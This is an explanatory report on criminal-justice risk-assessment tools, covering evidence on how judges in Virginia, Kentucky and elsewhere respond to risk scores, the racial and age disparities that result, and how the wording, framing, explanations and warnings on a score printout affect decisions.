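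The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent record and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It scores them on age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal history. If someone scores below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet, marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", recommends diversion, which the judge is free to ignore. Diversion means probation or, for people facing prison, possibly a shorter stay in jail.

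One of the two main comparisons in Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper of the same name is between people who scored just below the cutoff and people who scored just above it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from whether the box was ticked. The recommendation did affect sentences, since those just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

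Judges followed the tool's recommendation to divert in only 44% of cases, and they diverted 16% of the people for whom the tool did not recommend it. Most of this gap probably reflects differences between the two groups of defendants, since the recommendation's effect at the cutoff was much smaller.

The other comparison measures how sentences for eligible defendants changed after July 2002, relative to sentences for defendants the tool did not cover. It shows no net fall in incarceration. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to be stricter, though the state had intended the tool only to make sentences milder.

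Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable evidence of the crime reduction expected from moving jail time from low scorers to high scorers. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), they estimate that new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, a change small enough to be chance. The tool's weak predictions may be part of the reason. Its AUC was 0.58, and a more complex model they built from far more information reached only 0.59. They think people convicted of similar low-level crimes are harder to rank than a more mixed group.

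Virginia also had a separate tool for sex offences, which could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range. After Virginia introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges some protection from blame, and several judges told them so.

All these figures reflect prosecutors' choices as well as judges'. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the two sides already agreed on. The lawyers can see the risk score while they negotiate.

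### Mercy for the young, longer sentences for Black defendants

Age weighs heavily in Virginia's score. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison add only nine. But many judges treat youth as a reason for mercy, because they think young people are less to blame for their crimes and may grow out of offending.

In the 2019 analysis, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with the same score and guideline sentence, whether or not the tool recommended diversion. Their overrides undid only part of the tool's harm to young defendants. After the tool's introduction, people under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants, and their sentences became about 12% longer.

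Black defendants had the opposite experience. The table below converts estimates from the online appendix into percentages. All rows adjust for gender, marital status and employment, and each successive row compares people who are alike in more ways.

| Defendants with the same… | Black defendants' sentences, compared with others' | Sentences of people under 23, compared with older people's |
|---|---|---|
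| Risk score | 27% longer | 25% shorter |
| Risk score and guideline sentence | 15% longer | 24% shorter |
| Risk score, guideline sentence and judge | 12% longer | 23% shorter |
| All of these, and a second risk score | 13% longer | 23% shorter |

The researchers built the second risk score themselves and included race as a predictor. If judges had been responding to a real difference in risk that Virginia's tool missed, adding this score should have shrunk the racial gap, but it did not. Judges could still have been reacting to something that neither score captures.

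Despite these longer sentences, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap statewide. Judges had been sentencing Black defendants more harshly before the tool existed, much as in Court B. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the 2019 paper could not rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to White defendants'.

Black defendants fared worse in the courts that seemed to use the tool most. They became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to White defendants, and their sentences grew by about 17%. The incarceration result is only borderline. The researchers identified these courts by a noisy measure, the size of each judge's jump in sentences at the cutoff, and judges who respond strongly to a score may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The researchers call the finding a red flag and don't generalise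 from it, which seems right.

*AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (Tulane University, 2024) describes a separate study of the same tool, covering more than 50,000 convictions. The "AI" in the title is a checklist of points. Ho, a researcher at Tulane's business school, found that low-risk offenders became much more likely to avoid jail. Ho also found that judges mostly treated Black and White defendants alike on the basis of the score alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges rejected it more often for Black defendants, who were 6% less likely to get probation and served about a month longer on average than similar White defendants.

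The two studies disagree about where the unequal treatment occurs. Ho found it among people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 analysis found a clear difference only among people with higher scores, where judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants. The difference among low scorers could have been due to chance. A court that wants to fix the problem has to know which group is affected, because harsh overrides of a lenient recommendation are easy to find in the records and review, while leniency that judges show to only some high scorers is harder to spot.

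### How the effect faded

Judges paid most attention to the Virginia tool when it was new. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and was already smaller when the researchers moved their two-year window forward one year. In most later periods, they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

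The effects of early training and novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and learned little from it. Early effects also faded in Kentucky and Philadelphia, so a court should repeat any check for unequal treatment. Both the racial gap in overrides and any benefit to low-risk defendants could shrink as judges lose interest.

### What if judges had always complied?

Stevenson and Doleac simulated requiring judges to follow the tool, which is one possible remedy if overrides hurt Black defendants. The results depend on what "following the tool" means, because Virginia's tool recommends diversion for people with low scores but doesn't specify a sentence for everyone else. The researchers therefore tried four versions. The last three columns show changes in the chance of incarceration, in percentage points, compared with sentencing before the tool.

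| Low scorers get | Higher scorers get | All eligible defendants | Black defendants, relative to others | Under 23, relative to older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | Their actual sentence | −19 | +3 | +12 |
| No jail, or 12 months' jail if the guidelines say prison | Their actual sentence | −7 | 0 | +8 |
| No jail, or 12 months' jail if the guidelines say prison | The average for their score and guideline sentence | +5 | −2 | +11 |
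| No jail or prison | The average for their score and guideline sentence | −7 | +1 | +16 |

Three of the four versions reduce incarceration, but all of them incarcerate many more young people relative to older ones. The changes for Black defendants are too small to distinguish from zero, but under the first version their sentences would have grown by about 18% relative to others'. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a low score than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence, so a rule that spares every low scorer helps White defendants more.

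Compliance would have changed so much for young defendants because judges had been lenient with them before the tool arrived. It would have changed less for Black defendants because judges were already sentencing them more harshly. The simulations cannot show how much crime any version would have prevented, because of the selective outcomes problem.

They do show that not all of the judges' overrides are mistakes. A legislature that shares the judges' view of youth would not want full compliance with this score. It could make that view explicit by lowering the weight on age or writing an exception into the recommendations, instead of leaving each judge to grant mercy case by case.

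Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions. If so, the omitted payoff problem arises there too, and Kleinberg and colleagues may have mistaken some of the judges' deliberate leniency for bad prediction.

### Kentucky and the difference between courts

A racial gap can also grow even when every judge treats Black and White defendants alike. Imagine two counties that each have 100 defendants with the same low score. The first has 80 White defendants and 20 Black ones, and the second has 20 White and 80 Black. Before the tool is introduced, judges in both counties release half of each racial group. Afterwards, judges in the first county follow the tool's recommendation to release for 80% of each group, while judges in the second release 40% of each group.

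Across the two counties, 72 of the 100 White defendants now go free (64 in the first county and eight in the second), compared with 48 of the 100 Black defendants (16 and 32). The statewide gap has grown from zero to 24 percentage points, but checking any single judge would reveal no unequal treatment.

Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky, which has used pretrial risk scores since 1976 and in 2011 began recommending against cash bail for lower-risk defendants. The economist Alex Albright used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains. Stevenson and Doleac summarize early research on pretrial tools, including Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky, and write that racial gaps grew after courts adopted the tools. They attribute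 this largely to regional differences in how much judges used the tools. The same judge treating Black and White defendants with the same score differently would therefore explain, at most, a smaller share of the growth.

In Virginia, by contrast, comparing defendants who had the same judge reduced the racial gap in sentences only from 15% to 12%, so most of the gap arose within judges' own caseloads. The two states' results are not quite comparable, because Kentucky's is about how the gap grew rather than how large it was.

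The remedy also depends on the cause of the gap. If the gap arises because some courts ignore the recommendation, the state has to get those courts to use it. Telling individual judges to treat people equally won't help, because they already do. If the gap arises because judges treat defendants within their own caseloads unequally, it could remain even if every court followed the recommendation more often.

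### Two experiments with the score shown at random

Court records can never rule out that two defendants with the same score differed in some way the judge could see. Researchers can rule this out in an experiment because they write the case themselves. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant. The four versions of the experiment varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the judge received a risk assessment.

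The assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant but led to more severe sentences for the poor one, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the assessment may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. A judge might see a risk factor such as unemployment as bad luck in one defendant and as a sign of character in another, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

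The participants were real judges with sentencing experience, which makes the study more persuasive than most experiments on this subject. But they decided from a brief written description, without hearing from lawyers, and their decisions sent nobody to prison. The sample was also small for comparing the two defendants. If the judges were split evenly, about 85 saw each version, and the effect of the assessment on incarceration would have to differ between the defendants by roughly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. When an experiment this small does detect a difference, it will often exaggerate its size.

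In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited members of the public online, gave them descriptions of defendants and paid them according to how well they predicted what the defendants would do. Some participants also saw the prediction of a statistical model trained on past cases. These participants tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for White ones, and they still predicted less accurately than the model. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS abstract for a talk on this research, adds that seeing the predictions made participants more risk-averse.

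This supports the idea that people can apply an even-handed prediction unevenly, but it is much weaker evidence of how often judges do so. The participants had no legal training, no experience of defendants and no responsibility for the result. They were also only estimating risk, and judges who agree about the risk can still choose different sentences.

### Why a review of 21 studies looks more reassuring

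*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, a review by Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, contrasts with these findings. Of the 21 articles they found, ten reported that a tool neither created nor worsened a racial or ethnic gap, eight reported that it narrowed one, and only three reported unequal harm. In one of those three, White probationers with low scores received longer sentences than Black probationers with similar scores.

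That evidence points the other way from Virginia's. Five of the six articles that tested the PSA for this kind of harm found none that was significant. A county adopting a pretrial tool has no good reason to assume the tool will widen its racial gap, especially if its judges already treat Black defendants more harshly without one.

But the tally is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers rated only six articles as strong. Five of those found no unequal harm, and only two of the five compared the gap before and after a tool was adopted, which the reviewers consider the best design. One of the others simulated what would have happened if officials had followed the tool, so it provides no evidence about how they override it.

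The review counts the 2019 Virginia paper as one of three articles showing harm, and the reviewers rated it weak, partly because of questions about its statistical model. The paper found no change in the racial gap statewide, and found harm only in the courts that used the tool most. Another reader could fairly have counted it as showing no effect, so this kind of count depends a good deal on which result one takes from each paper.

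The review also could not have detected some of the effects described above. It covered only race and ethnicity, so it did not examine the increase in young people's sentences. It left out experiments with written cases, such as the study of poor and affluent defendants. All 21 articles came from the United States, and 16 dealt with decisions before conviction.

Small studies can also miss a gap. Stevenson and Doleac found a 3-percentage-point difference in how often judges diverted Black and White defendants with higher scores. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, a court would need roughly 2,300 defendants in each group, all with comparable scores. If the rates were 20% and 30%, it would need about 290 in each group. A small county that finds no significant difference after a year can therefore conclude only that the gap is probably not huge. It can pool its cases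 with those of neighbouring counties, but it would then need to compare defendants who had the same judge, or differences between the counties would look like unequal treatment within them.

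## Choosing how to state the risk: labels, percentages and framing

A Dane County commissioner who opens Daniel Cole's printout sees a score of 4, on a scale of 1 to 6, for the risk that Cole will miss court. Officials could have expressed the same prediction as a word, a percentage, a number of people out of 100 or a rank among defendants. All of these can be accurate, and switching between them costs very little compared with building a better tool. But people may react differently to the same risk depending on how it is stated, so a county that doesn't test its wording may be changing decisions without knowing it.

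### One risk in five forms

Suppose a tool estimates a 20% chance that Cole will miss court if the commissioner releases him. It gives him a score of 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the county labels any risk of 20% or more "high".

| Form | Wording on the printout | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | High risk of missing court | Where "high" begins, and that most people with Cole's score come to court |
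| Point score | 7 out of 10 | How likely someone with a 7 is to miss court |
| Percentage | 20% chance of missing court | Which people the figure comes from, and over what period |
| Frequency | Of 100 defendants like Mr Cole, 20 will miss court | How they are like him, and what the other 80 will do |
| Rank | Higher risk than 75% of defendants | How likely any of them is to miss court |

A hurried reader could mistake the point score for a 70% chance and the rank for a 75% chance, when the actual chance is 20%. The same rank can also correspond to almost any level of risk. In a county where nearly everyone returns to court, a defendant could rank as riskier than three-quarters of the others and still have only a 5% chance of missing a court date.

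Equal steps on a point scale can also represent unequal changes in risk. In Boone County's figures, the likelihood of staying arrest-free drops nine percentage points between new-arrest scores of 3 and 4, but only eight between scores of 4 and 6.

A percentage should specify which people it describes and over what period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, criticizes the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for omitting these details. It recommends wording that includes them, such as the share of people with pre-diabetes who develop diabetes every year. The equivalent for Cole would be that 20% of the people this county released with his score missed at least one hearing before their cases ended.

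An expert could quote very different percentages for the same man and the same score, depending on the comparison group. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* gives two figures for men who score 6 on the Static-99R, a tool that predicts whether sexual offenders will reoffend. In a research sample of high-risk men, 31.2% were arrested again for a sexual offence within five years. The estimate from a more routine sample is 14.7%.

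### Why 20 in 100 can sound worse than 20%

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, compared percentages with frequencies. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read about patients hospitalized with mental disorders and judged whether each would harm someone within six months of discharge. They judged a patient to be much more dangerous when they read his risk as a frequency than as an equal probability.

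The wording also affected what clinicians said they would do. In one comparison from this research, described by Slovic, Peters and colleagues in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, 41% of clinicians who read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to Mr Jones would commit an act of violence refused to discharge him. Among those who instead read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing one, 21% refused. The two statements give the same risk, but the refusal rates differed by 20 percentage points. By comparison, showing judges the PSA in Utah or Dane County raised agreement with its recommendations by about six points.

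The researchers explain the gap by the images each wording brings to mind. In follow-up studies, "20%" made people think of one patient who probably wouldn't hurt anyone, while "20 out of 100" made them think of the 20 who would, with images such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone".

People tend to picture the first number in a frequency and neglect the second. When people were offered a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean, many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10, even though they knew the odds were worse. Similarly, according to Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders*, most people consider a risk of 1,286 in 10,000 worse than one of 24.14 in 100, which is nearly twice as high. A court that uses frequencies should therefore keep the second number the same on every printout.

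The effect may depend on the reader. In *Communicating violence risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Only those who worked in forensic facilities made more cautious decisions when the risk was stated as a frequency or the violence was described vividly. Judges might respond similarly, because they too read about violence at work, or they might be harder to shock.

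It is also uncertain whether the effect extends to bail. Much of the research on wording concerns violence by psychiatric patients. *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (Scurich and John, 2011), for example, is about hearings on whether to keep someone in a psychiatric hospital. A missed court date is much less frightening to picture than an assault. If the effect comes from picturing the outcome, switching from percentages to frequencies should matter more for a score that predicts violent arrests than for one that predicts missed hearings.

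### Labels and numbers

Varela and colleagues compared labels with numbers in *Same Score, Different Message* (2014), which Palo Alto University summarizes. They gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a short account of a sexual offender with a Static-99R score of either 1 or 6. They stated the score in one of three ways, so about 35 people read each of the six versions.

| Form | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
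|---|---|---|
| Label | Low risk | High risk |
| Reoffending rate in a research sample | 9.4% within five years | 31.2% within five years |
| Comparison with the typical sexual offender | Three-quarters of his rate | 2.91 times his rate |

In Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*, participants rated from 1 to 6 how likely Mr Donaldson was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and whether he needed the strictest supervision, and the researchers combined the three ratings. People who saw the labels rated the high scorer as clearly riskier than the low scorer. The difference was small among people who saw the comparison to a typical offender, and it almost disappeared among those who saw the percentages, although one percentage was more than three times the other.

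The labels did not necessarily give people an accurate picture. Across all six versions, 95% of participants thought that Mr Donaldson would commit another sexual offence within five years. Of those who had read that his rate was about three-quarters of the typical offender's, almost 80% said that he was more likely than other offenders to do it again. Participants also tended to call low scores unimportant and hard to understand. They seem to have already held a strong belief about sexual offenders and dismissed whatever contradicted it.

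Judges may do the same with low scores if they already believe that most defendants abscond. But they see defendants come back to court every day, so their expectations are probably closer to the truth than jurors' expectations about sexual crime. A later adaptation of the experiment, *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, found that people's perceptions of the risk depended partly on their own personalities, so no wording is likely to work equally well for everyone.

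Jurors can also badly misread a label that comes without a number. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested different statements of a defendant's risk on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Those told only that he was a "medium" risk severely overestimated his likelihood of violence, according to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*. Adding worked examples or pictures to the numbers did not change how people saw the risk. None of the formats changed the sentence people chose or whether they would release him.

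Professionals also vary widely in how they interpret a label such as "high risk", and two similar tools may put the same person in different categories, according to *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*. One commissioner might take "high risk" to mean a 20% chance and another a 60% chance. If they then disagree about Cole, it may be because they understand the label differently rather than because they view the case differently.

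### The experiment with judges

Very few studies have tested these effects on judges. The most relevant is *Communicating violence risk*, an experiment on civil commitment that shares its main title with the 2002 survey of psychologists. It counted only four earlier studies of how people respond to different ways of stating violence risk, two of which were the surveys of clinicians by Slovic and colleagues and by Monahan and colleagues.

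A national sample of 403 American judges took part, about 18% of those invited. Each read one of ten versions of a case, which used five types of message, each in a high-risk and a low-risk form. Three types stated a prediction, as a label, a probability or a frequency. The other two described the person's risk or explained how to manage it.

Judges rated a label as more useful evidence than a probability or a frequency, but their rulings were no stricter or milder when they saw a label. All three kinds of prediction led to stricter rulings than the other two types of message. Strictness also varied with the judges' legal philosophy and with how much they feared releasing someone who would then turn violent.

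The lack of a difference between the three formats is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 80 judges saw each one. If the rulings had been a simple yes or no, 80 judges per format would have been just enough for a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the clinicians' 20 points, but far too few to detect a gap of five or ten. A five-point difference would still matter to a court that handles thousands of cases a year.

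It would also be a mistake to choose labels because judges like them, since a preference for one form doesn't show that it leads to better decisions. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, a study of a tool for assessing suicide risk, 11 of 15 clinicians preferred percentages to labels, and some criticized labels as misleading. The clinicians also wanted more help interpreting the percentages.

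### "80% return" or "20% do not"

A county that uses percentages must still choose whether to report the success rate or the failure rate. "80% of people with this score come to every hearing" and "20% miss at least one" give the same information, so a judge who would release Cole after reading one should also release him after reading the other.

Framing means presenting equivalent facts in ways that draw attention to different sides of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list it among the biases that experiments have found in jurors and professional judges. Judges will probably release more people when they read how many defendants return to court than when they read how many don't, but the size of the difference for a bail score is unknown.

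Framing can also change how different two defendants appear. If one has a 10% risk of missing court and another has a 20% risk, the second is twice as likely to miss it. Expressed as chances of attending, the figures are 90% and 80%, which look much closer. A county that reports the risk of failure may therefore encourage judges to treat high and low scorers more differently, whether or not it also makes them stricter or milder overall.

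Boone County's table and Montana's sample report already state risk as the likelihood of staying arrest-free. But Boone County prints its success rates next to a scale named after failure to appear, so a higher score means more risk while a higher percentage means less. A commissioner with three minutes for a case could confuse the two.

Slovic and colleagues cite an argument by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler that no framing is neutral, so whoever presents the information should use the frame most likely to benefit the person deciding. That advice suits a patient choosing a treatment, because she bears the result. But a judge decides for other people, and what benefits the defendant may not benefit a possible victim. An official who picks a frame because it increases releases is making bail policy, even if the statistic is accurate.

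The fairest solution is probably to print both numbers: "Of 100 people with this score, 80 come to every hearing and 20 miss at least one." This may not remove the framing effect completely, because judges could still react more strongly to the 20 or to whichever number comes first.

### Near-identical defendants with different labels

A tool's raw output is usually a probability, so someone has to decide where each label, such as "high risk", begins. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35% risk of reoffending should count as high, and whether the line should be lower for violent crime. The answers depend on how a county weighs failed releases against needless jailing, so they can't come from data.

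With the county's line at 20% in the invented example, the labels exaggerate some differences in risk and hide others. Cole, at 20%, is "high". A woman at 19% is "medium", though out of 100 people like Cole, only one more would miss court than out of 100 people like her. A man at 45% gets the same label as Cole, though he is more than twice as likely to miss court. The problem also arises outside courts. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026) warns that bands of low, medium and high can obscure differences in risk, and notes that current guidance favours giving individual probabilities.

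The line also offers a way to measure what the word does, by comparing people just above and just below it, as Stevenson and Doleac did at Virginia's cutoff. Imagine that judges set cash bail for the following shares of defendants:

| Estimated risk | Label | Share given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Medium | 30% |
| 19% | Medium | 31% |
| 20% | High | 40% |
| 21% | High | 41% |

Cash bail becomes one percentage point more common with each extra point of risk, except at the cutoff for the "high" label, where it rises by nine percentage points. The label accounts for eight of those nine, beyond the one expected from the general trend.

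This comparison works only if nothing else changes at 20%. If crossing that cutoff also triggers a recommendation or automatic supervision, the jump measures the combined effect of the label and those other changes. The Virginia evidence has this problem because the ticked box gave judges advice as well as a classification. The comparison would also fail if staff could adjust a borderline defendant's record to move him across the cutoff. An unusual number of defendants just below it would be a warning sign.

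Comparing a court before and after it adopts a tool can help to estimate the effect of the tool as a whole, but it cannot isolate the effect of the label, because the prediction, its label and the attention that comes with a new system all arrive at once. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, for example, uses more than 10,000 court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, introduced COMPAS.

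Printing the percentage beside the label should make the jump smaller, because the judge can then see that Cole is barely over the cutoff. A county could also use more labels, but each new label would add another cutoff with people just above and below it.

### Does seeing a score make risk count for more?

Any score, however worded, draws attention to risk. A bail judge also has to consider the defendant's liberty, job and family, but the printout has no number for those. A score could therefore change decisions either by changing the judge's estimate of the risk, which is its purpose, or by leading the judge to give the same risk more weight against everything else.

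Comparing decisions with and without a score cannot show whether the score changed people's estimates of risk or their priorities. In an experiment with 83 law students, a risk assessment led to a longer sentence for a high-risk defendant and a shorter one for a low-risk defendant. Either change, or both, could explain this result. The same limitation applies to the larger experiment in which Skeem and colleagues asked judges to sentence a poor or an affluent defendant.

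*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an experiment with 2,140 members of the public recruited online. About half dealt with bail and the rest with government loans for home improvements. Within each setting, half saw a statistical prediction as a percentage in steps of ten, with no recommendation. Three-quarters of the participants decided whether to detain defendants or refuse loans. The others only estimated the risk, and the researchers paid them more for accurate estimates.

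The researchers used different people for estimates and decisions because asking decision-makers to estimate the risk would have drawn their attention to it. For each defendant or applicant, they averaged the estimates separately for people who saw the prediction and people who did not. They took each average as the risk perceived by the decision-makers who had seen the same information. They could then test whether people treated the same perceived risk differently after seeing a prediction. The figures below come from their statistical model.

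| Setting and perceived risk | Without a prediction | With a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, 30% risk | 28% detained | 22% detained |
| Bail, 60% risk | 70% detained | 79% detained |
| Loan, 30% risk | 9% refused | 19% refused |

In the bail setting, participants who saw a prediction were more lenient than those who did not when the risk was below about 42%, and harsher when it was above that. Overall, they detained slightly fewer people. But in simulations, the extra weight they gave to risk widened the gap between Black and White detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, because White defendants had lower perceived risks and so benefited more from the leniency.

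In the loan experiment, the prediction cut the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more loans, but refusals stayed at 22% to 23%. Green and Chen conclude that the prediction made people more averse to risk, which cancelled the benefit of better estimates. Participants did not seem to notice this change, and those who saw predictions expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

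Another possible explanation for the loan results is that many of the people who made decisions ignored the prediction. The people who estimated risks had a financial incentive to copy it, because it answered the question they were asked, but the decision-makers did not have to use it. If many of them ignored it, their own view of the risk would have stayed near 38%, and refusals would have stayed the same without anyone becoming more cautious. This is hard to rule out because the study uses one group's estimates to represent the other's.

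The bail results may also have another explanation. Without a prediction, people's estimates of the same defendant's risk probably vary widely, which makes the link between the average estimate and the decision look weaker. Showing everyone the same prediction would bring their estimates closer together and make the link look stronger, even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the prediction merely made people more confident in their estimates.

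The concern is still reasonable, and the experiment with judges gives it some support, because predictions in any format led to stricter rulings than other descriptions of risk. But neither study shows that a PSA printout makes bail judges care more about risk, and in Utah the printout made them somewhat more lenient. Green and Chen also did not vary the form of the prediction, so it is unknown whether a percentage draws less attention to risk than the word "high".

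### What to print and what to test

Some choices are safe without further research because they only remove ambiguity. A county should not print a point score, label or rank without the rate it stands for. It should name the event, the period and the people behind the figure, and use the same denominator throughout. Public Safety Canada found that the most accurate statements of risk were those that gave it in several forms. For Cole, that might be:

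*High risk (20% or more). Of every 100 people with this score whom the county released in the past three years, 80 came to every hearing and 20 missed at least one.*

Nobody knows whether this would lead a bail judge to release more people, fewer, or the same number as "7 out of 10" would. In experiments, the wording changed clinicians' decisions but not those of jurors and judges, who were studied in small samples. None of these experiments gave bail judges the same pretrial score in different words. A county should not promise that a new format will reduce its jail population.

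Testing all five forms at once would take an impractical number of judges. If each judge ruled on one written case and about half set cash bail, detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between two forms would take roughly 390 judges per form. Comparing only two forms and giving every judge a series of cases makes more sense. A busy court could also test the two forms on real cases, using one in some randomly chosen weeks and the other in the rest. If decisions within the same week tend to be alike, this test would need somewhat more cases than one that randomly assigns a form to each case.

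The test should measure understanding as well as decisions. After judges rule, they should be asked how many of 100 people with that score would come to every hearing. Their answers may depend on the options offered. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found that clinicians gave lower estimates when the response scale had finer distinctions between small probabilities, and instruction in making such judgments did not remove the effect. If judges wrote in their own number, they would at least not be choosing from options the researchers had spaced.

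## Adding explanations and warnings, and choosing when to show the score

Once a county has settled how to word a score, it could also explain how the tool arrived at Daniel Cole's scores, warn that the tool makes mistakes, or hold back the printout until the commissioner has formed her own view. All three are meant to help judges follow good scores and override bad ones. Researchers have tested explanations on a handful of judges, but they have tested warnings and timing almost entirely on members of the public recruited online.

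### Explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the facts that would change the tool's output. For Cole, it might read, "If he had not missed court last spring, both of his scores would be 3 instead of 4." This should show the judge how much the scores depend on a single fact. If Cole's lawyer could prove that the court sent the notice to an old address, the commissioner would know how much difference that makes to the scores.

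In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues tested such explanations on eight state judges who already used the PSA at work and had been on the bench for an average of 16 years. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud through an average of 4.4 fictional cases based on real ones from Iowa. For each case, they read the charge, the defendant's record and the PSA's recommendation, and made a decision. Then they saw the explanation and could change their decision.

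All eight judges at first mistook the explanations for facts about the defendant. One judge read what the tool would recommend if a man had missed court once instead of twice, and concluded that he had missed court only once. When explanations included a hypothetical pending charge, judges asked what the charge was. Some explanations listed both changes that would make the recommendation milder and changes that would make it stricter, which led one judge to ask, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?"

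In a real hearing, this mistake could put someone in jail because of a conviction that exists only in an example. The study had only eight judges, whom the researchers found through direct requests and personal contacts. Still, if fewer than half of all judges misread these explanations, the chance that eight randomly chosen judges would all misread them is less than 1 in 250.

After the researchers cleared up the confusion, the judges ignored the explanations. One judge asked the question that became the paper's title. The researchers wondered whether their instructions had caused this, so they gave the last four judges a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then say correctly what the explanations meant, but they also ignored them.

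Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training is the reason. Lawyers constantly ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, for example whether a pedestrian would have been hurt if the driver had slowed down, but they don't ask what would have happened if the driver had had a different past. The explanations were also about how the tool works, but the judges thought their job was to decide about the person in front of them.

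Another, simpler reason may be that an explanation of the scores was of little use to several judges, who said they gave the scores little weight and looked mainly at the charge and the facts behind the scores. The judges had also announced a decision before they saw the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The study can't show what would happen if the explanation appeared with the score.

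One judge did see a use for the explanations. If a defendant had missed court years ago but had since been through treatment, this judge might want to know what the tool would recommend without the old missed date. A county could let the judge or a lawyer name a disputed fact and have the clerk's program recalculate the scores without it. Judges may find this easier to understand than a list of hypothetical changes, because it would answer a question about the actual defendant. This approach still needs testing.

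Explanations have not helped other people much either. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen gave some online workers a list of the facts that had notably raised or lowered a prediction. These workers predicted defendants' behaviour no more accurately than those who saw only the prediction. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) tested counterfactual and ordinary explanations and found that they did not make people's predictions more accurate, fairer and more reliable all at once.

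In the interviews, one judge also said that trainers had asked judges to follow the PSA's recommendations so that researchers could assess how well it worked. The PSA's developer says that judges don't have to follow the recommendations. An instruction like this would raise agreement rates without changing what judges think of the tool, so evaluators should find out what judges heard in training.

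### Warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges who see COMPAS scores at sentencing must also receive written warnings about the tool's limitations. One of the warnings is that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The court expected judges to use their discretion with each score and intended the warnings to help them.

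Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's warnings on 878 members of the American public who had served on juries. Participants decided on bail in 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and how confident they felt, but did not change whether they granted bail or make them better at recognising who would reoffend.

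The researchers then tried to make the warnings work:

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information about the tool's low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| No decision before seeing the prediction | Warnings still did not change bail decisions |
| More cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
| Feedback, and payment for correct answers | Small effect that could be chance |
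| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | People followed the tool less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The last result is the most worrying, because people rejected good advice more readily than bad. But it comes from one of many versions, so it could be due to chance, and participants were paid for correct answers, which judges are not. The lack of an effect in the other versions is more convincing because it recurred. Even so, the participants were jurors, not judges, and they decided on bail, while the court wrote its warnings for sentencing.

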